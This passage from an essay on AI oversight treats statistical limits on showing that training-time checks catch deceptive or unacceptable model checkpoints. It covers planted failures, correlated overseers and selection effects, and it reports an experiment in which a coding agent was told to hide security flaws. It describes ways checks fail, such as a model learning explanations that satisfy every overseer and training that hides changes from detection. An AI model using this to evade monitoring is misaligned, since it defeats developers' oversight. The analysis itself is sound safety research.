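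A single agent with a 1% chance of failing each year will almost certainly fail within a thousand years. Suppose instead that there are five such agents, and they lose control only if at least three fail in the same year. If fewer fail, the majority restores them. If failures are independent, the chance of losing control within a thousand years is about 1%. That chance rises to more than 60% if a tenth of each agent's failures have a cause common to all five.

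The first participant doubted that the agents would stay separate or that their failures would be independent. He replied that agents that run on connected hardware and exchange code may have no stable boundaries, and that if one agent takes over another, their failures become correlated even if they weren't before. He also questioned whether the other agents could always control one that had gained an advantage, and he thought the comparison with democracy was misleading because human citizens have similar needs. The second participant wasn't persuaded that this justified near-certainty of failure, and the two never agreed on how to settle the question.

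Developers have more control over a group of overseers than over agents spread through the world. They can run each check on a separate machine and withhold its verdict from the other overseers until all have reported, so that none of them relies on another's mistake. But the overseers must all examine the same checkpoint. If it has learned to produce an explanation that satisfies any language model reading it, isolating the overseers will not prevent them all from accepting it.

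## Whether the required reliability can be shown in advance

A developer who will accept a 1% risk of failure over 10,000 checkpoints needs a per-checkpoint failure probability, ε, of about one in a million. Several good checks on each checkpoint might achieve this, but the developer would also need evidence that ε is that low, preferably before anyone relies on the finished model. The most direct evidence is a long record without failures, and a smaller ε requires a longer record.

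### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If each trial fails with probability ε, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − ε)^n. The 95% upper bound on ε is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05

For small ε, the left-hand side is close to e^(−nε), so nε is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The bound is therefore

ε ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing directly that ε is at most one in a million would take 3 million clean steps, or 300 full runs of the example. A developer who could accept a 10% risk over the run would still need about 28 runs. Dividing each run into more steps wouldn't help, because a longer chain needs a smaller ε. The number of clean runs is always about 3 divided by the acceptable risk.

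One clean run is very weak evidence, because it bounds ε at 3 in 10,000, which would allow a 95% risk in the next run. In the running example, where ε is 1 in 10,000, 37% of runs would be clean anyway. A single failure among the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 470 runs instead of 300.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a record this good would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the failure rate were above the bound. It is not the probability that ε lies below the bound.

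The developer must also know that each step really held, which requires a better audit than the check being tested. If that audit found only half of the failures the check missed, the bound would double to 6/n.

### Estimating the two rates separately

Developers can show a much lower ε if they know how often training makes a model unacceptable. If the arrival rate, c, were known to be 1 in 1,000, a miss rate, m, of 1 in 1,000 would make ε one in a million. To test the miss rate, developers can plant failures by deliberately making models unacceptable, so that they know what the check should find. By the rule of three, about 3,000 planted failures would support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 if the check caught them all. About 300 would be enough if developers accepted a 10% risk over the run.

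Planted failures would also expose a poor check quickly. A check that misses 10% of unacceptable models has only a 1% chance of catching 44 in a row. But the 3,000 trials must be independent. If developers made 100 slightly different copies of each of 30 faulty models, and the check always gave the same verdict on every copy, they would have only 30 independent trials and an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate.

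Estimating c is harder because developers see only the changes that a check catches. Nine true alarms in 10,000 stretches of training could mean that there were nine unacceptable changes and the check caught them all. They could also mean that there were 90 and the check missed 81. The rate of true alarms is c × (1 − m), so

ε = rate of true alarms × m / (1 − m)

If planted failures had already shown that m was at most 1 in 1,000, nine true alarms per run would imply a risk of at most about 0.9%. But a process that averages 16 true alarms per run could also produce nine, and the risk could then be as high as 1.6%.

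This calculation needs alarms from a run that has already happened. Before a new run, developers would have to assume that c will be about the same as in the earlier run, even though the model may be larger and the training data different. The sudden changes in the fine-tuning experiments on insecure code show that c can differ greatly even between parts of one run. Developers who assumed nothing about c would have to allow for a value of 1. They would then need a miss rate of one in a million, and supporting that rate would take 3 million planted failures.

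### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced the same difficulty when computers took over critical controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take an average of 114 years.

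The reliability required of a training run is less extreme than that required of a flight control program, but each trial takes far longer. A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second can run 3 million trials, one per input, in about 83 hours, while an AI developer gets one trial from each stretch of training.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. In a program Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a similar slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time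 rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A developer who improved a check after every planted failure it missed could expect the same diminishing returns.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what somebody with no prior knowledge of a system should conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of another t hours without one is

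t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean record of any length therefore has an even chance of lasting that long again. By this formula, one clean training run would give a 50% chance that the next is clean, and a 99% chance would require 99 clean runs. The rule of three requires 300 because it excludes all but the lowest failure rates, while this formula averages over the possible rates.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered an argument that closely resembles the induction over checkpoints. Engineers make a small change to a trusted design, use the new version until it has a convincing record, and then make the next change. Littlewood and Strigini thought this could work when the parts of a system interact simply. But a fix can introduce a new fault, and some large programs eventually reach a stage where another fix is as likely to do harm as good. A checkpoint in a training run also has no time to build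 a record, because training soon replaces it.

Developers can't show the required reliability by testing several checks separately and multiplying their miss rates, because the multiplication assumes that the checks' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli imagined two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times more often than if their failures were independent. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. To show that three checks jointly miss at most 1 in 1,000 unacceptable models, developers would have to test all three together on 3,000 planted failures.

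One response is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. In a training run, the option of rewinding could reduce the reliability needed, so that a 10% miss rate may be good enough. Catching all of about 29 planted failures would support that figure.

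### What prior confidence can add

Developers usually know something about a check before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An assessor who has to supply one may add beliefs that no evidence supports. Conservative Bayesian methods require only a few statements that the assessor can defend, then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

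Zhao, Salako and colleagues proved a result of this kind for self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor has confidence w that a failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal, g, and wants to show that it is below a looser bound, b. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the looser bound should be at least

w(1 − g)^n / [w(1 − g)^n + (1 − w)(1 − b)^n]

In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and a system that misses the goal is only just worse than b. These two systems are as hard to tell apart as the assessor's beliefs allow.

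Suppose developers are 90% confident that their check misses at most 1 in 10,000 unacceptable models, and want 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 1,000. By this formula, the check must catch about 830 planted failures in a row, instead of 3,000. If their initial confidence were 50%, it would have to catch about 3,270. The saving therefore depends on the initial 90% confidence, which needs its own evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults, but nobody has such a record for audits of deception.

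*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) uses a stronger kind of prior belief, that the software may contain no faults. If a developer were 90% sure that ε was exactly zero, the risk over the first run would be at most 10%. A clean first run would reduce the worst-case risk for the second to 2.6%. That worst case occurs when ε leaves about half of all runs clean, so the first run could easily be clean and the second still fail. A proof could support a belief that ε is zero, as Yudkowsky hoped, but an inspection with a known miss rate can't.

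These calculations assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. They found that an assessor who starts without enough confidence can eventually become less confident that the system is reliable enough after a long record of successes. In some cases, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few. If failures come in clusters, a long clean record may only mean that testing has not yet reached a cluster.

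The records must also separate missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, showed that records which combine the two can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their invented log, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two misses and two false alarms. If a check on training had the same record and only four of the 50,000 checkpoints were unacceptable, it would be right 99.992% of the time but miss half of the unacceptable checkpoints.

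### Conditions that change during training

An estimate of ε is useful only if it still holds in the run the developer cares about. In 2013, Yudkowsky objected to Steinhardt that a change of context breaks a statistical guarantee. That objection applies here, and so does the reply that not all tests need identically distributed trials. Yudkowsky then asked what test could show that a failure probability was at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. The reply was that this depends on the guarantee. For example, a statistician needs far fewer samples to show, with that level of confidence, that two averages differ by at most 0.01.

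For example, about 1.2 million independent measurements on a scale from 0 to 1 are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01, with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a larger error. But an error of 0.01 is 10,000 times larger than the ε that a training run needs.

Steinhardt's point also applies to the rule of three. If ε_t varies from step to step, the chance of a clean record is still the product of the factors 1 − ε_t, which is at most e^(−Σε_t). A clean record therefore bounds the sum at 3 and the average at 3/n, even if the trials were not alike. But this is an average over the steps that developers tested, and applying it to future steps still requires assuming that they resemble the tested ones. If 300 clean runs of a small model bounded the average ε at one in a million, but ε were ten times higher for a larger model, the risk over one run of the larger model could be almost 10%.

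Butler and Finelli noted that a failure rate that changes over time needs more testing, because engineers must test the system in the state it will be in at each time of interest. Developers who wanted to show a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 separately at ten stages of training would need about 30,000 planted failures. They couldn't make the planted failures for the last stage until they had a model as capable as the one expected at that stage.

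Some conservative Bayesian methods carry evidence over from an older version of a system to a newer one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended theirs to cars that receive a major software update or move to new surroundings. These methods require a prior belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related, for example that the new version is probably no worse. But in a training run, the purpose of the check is to determine whether the new version is worse.

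### Failures that nobody planted

Testing a check on planted failures shows how well it finds the faults that developers know how to create. Researchers call a model with a deliberate fault a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. In an online discussion, Hubinger thought researchers could test interpretability tools this way if they had good enough model organisms of deception, but said that those in an experiment on "sleeper agents" were nowhere near good enough.

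Another participant asked what would justify confidence in the result. Developers would need some theoretical reason to believe that their model organisms covered the ways deception could begin. He expected gaps because the same understanding of deception produces both the model organisms and the tools. If researchers have failed to imagine a kind of failure, they probably won't have planted it, and the check will probably miss it too. If 1% of real unacceptable changes were of a kind that nobody had planted and the check missed them all, the miss rate would be at least 1%, ten times the allowed maximum, despite a perfect score on 3,000 planted failures. The risk over the run would be about 10%.

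A planted set can also contain every kind of failure but in the wrong proportions. Bishop and Povyakalo studied this problem in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, for protection systems tested on a different mix of demands from the one they meet in use. Suppose one kind of failure makes up half of all real unacceptable changes but only 30 of the 3,000 planted failures. Catching all 30 still allows a miss rate of almost 10% for that kind, so the overall miss rate could be nearly 5%, and the risk over the run nearly 40%. Correcting for the mix requires knowing the real proportions, which are even harder to estimate than c.

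Developers could ask a separate team that doesn't know how the check works to invent the planted failures. This should make the planted set less likely to omit the same failures the tools miss, though the team would still share the field's general ideas about deception.

### Selecting for models that pass

A miss rate measured before training may also change because developers respond to the check's verdicts. It does not change if they simply discard every rejected model and train again from the same acceptable checkpoint, with only the random choices different. In the running example, a model that passes under this procedure has about a 0.01% chance of being unacceptable, however many attempts it took.

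This holds only if c is known. When it isn't, a series of rejections suggests that c is high, as in the earlier example of a poor training method. Suppose developers think a method is equally likely to produce unacceptable models 1% of the time or 90% of the time. If m is 10%, a model that passes at the first attempt has about an 8% chance of being unacceptable, and one that passes after four rejections has a 48% chance.

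Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis*, observed this effect when language models solved mathematics problems and an automatic verifier marked the solutions. Human experts re-examined some of the solutions that had passed. They found that 28% were wrong when a passing solution appeared within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. When a language model replaced the experts as judge, the figures were much lower, at 12%, 18% and 24%. Developers who relied on such a judge to measure a check's reliability would have overestimated it.

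Training guided by the check is more dangerous, since it can raise m itself. Suppose the check can detect nine in ten unacceptable changes and never detects the tenth. If training on its verdicts removed all the detectable ones, c would fall to 1 in 10,000 and m would rise to 100%, leaving ε at 1 in 10,000. If training instead hid one in ten of the detectable changes from the check and removed the rest, ε would nearly double and the risk over the run would rise from 63% to 85%. If it hid them all, ε would be 1 in 1,000 and the run would be practically certain to include a missed change. In all three cases, an estimate based on planted failures from before the training would still put the miss rate at 10%.

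Rao and colleagues also trained models on the solutions that had passed. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 20.7% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained on solutions from up to 16 attempts per problem, and 21.7% when trained on solutions from two, although the 16-attempt method supplied three times as many examples. They attribute the lower score to lucky guesses, which are solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. But the difference is small, and they also argue that learning from rare solutions forces a larger and less stable change in the model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier's mistakes. Developers could measure more directly how much training weakens a check by using the newly trained model to make a second set of planted failures, and ensuring that this set never influences training.

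### Holding an average rate

Another approach is to adjust the strictness of oversight as results come in, without first estimating how reliable it is. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this for an AI agent that chooses among several possible actions, one of which is a safe default. Several weaker overseers score each action. The more their scores differ from those for the default, the larger the penalty on the action. A number λ sets the weight of this penalty, and after every step a program updates it:

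λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η × (ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the target rate of violations, η sets the size of the adjustments, and ℓ_t is 1 if the last action was a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation makes the system stricter, and each safe action makes it slightly more lenient.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T steps with V violations, λ has changed by η × (V − αT). There is some level, λ_max, at which the penalty is so heavy that the agent always takes the default, so violations stop and λ can rise no further than λ_max + η. It follows that

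V ≤ αT + (λ_max − λ_0)/η + 1

where λ_0 is the starting value. Dividing by T shows that the average rate of violations can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks as T grows. The steps don't have to be independent or alike, and the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. For average rates, this answers Yudkowsky's objection about changes of context.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks. In half of them, on average, they instructed a coding agent to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten weaker models each judged the proposed code after seeing only four other files from the project. With a target of 10%, the system accepted flawed code in 9.7% of tasks, compared with 55% without oversight. It solved 15.3% of the tasks, compared with 29% without oversight and 12% when it always took the default. In a text-based game with the same target,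 ethical violations occurred at 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% without oversight.

A guarantee on the average violation rate does not bound the chance of a single irrecoverable failure. At a 10% target, the guarantee allows about 1,000 violations in 10,000 steps, any of which could be irrecoverable. Lowering the target to one in a million reduces αT to 0.01, but the other terms in the bound remain, so the guarantee still allows at least one violation unless λ starts above λ_max. If λ starts at λ_max + η, the guarantee allows none, but λ then falls so slowly that the agent takes the default at all 10,000 steps. If the default in a training run were to keep the last accepted checkpoint, the model would never improve.

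The method also adjusts in response to violations, so somebody has to notice them. An unacceptable checkpoint that passes unnoticed counts as a success and makes the next check more lenient. If the failure is irrecoverable, making later checks stricter doesn't undo it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. In a training run, it would be better suited to controlling false alarms, because developers discover them when they investigate and they do no lasting harm.
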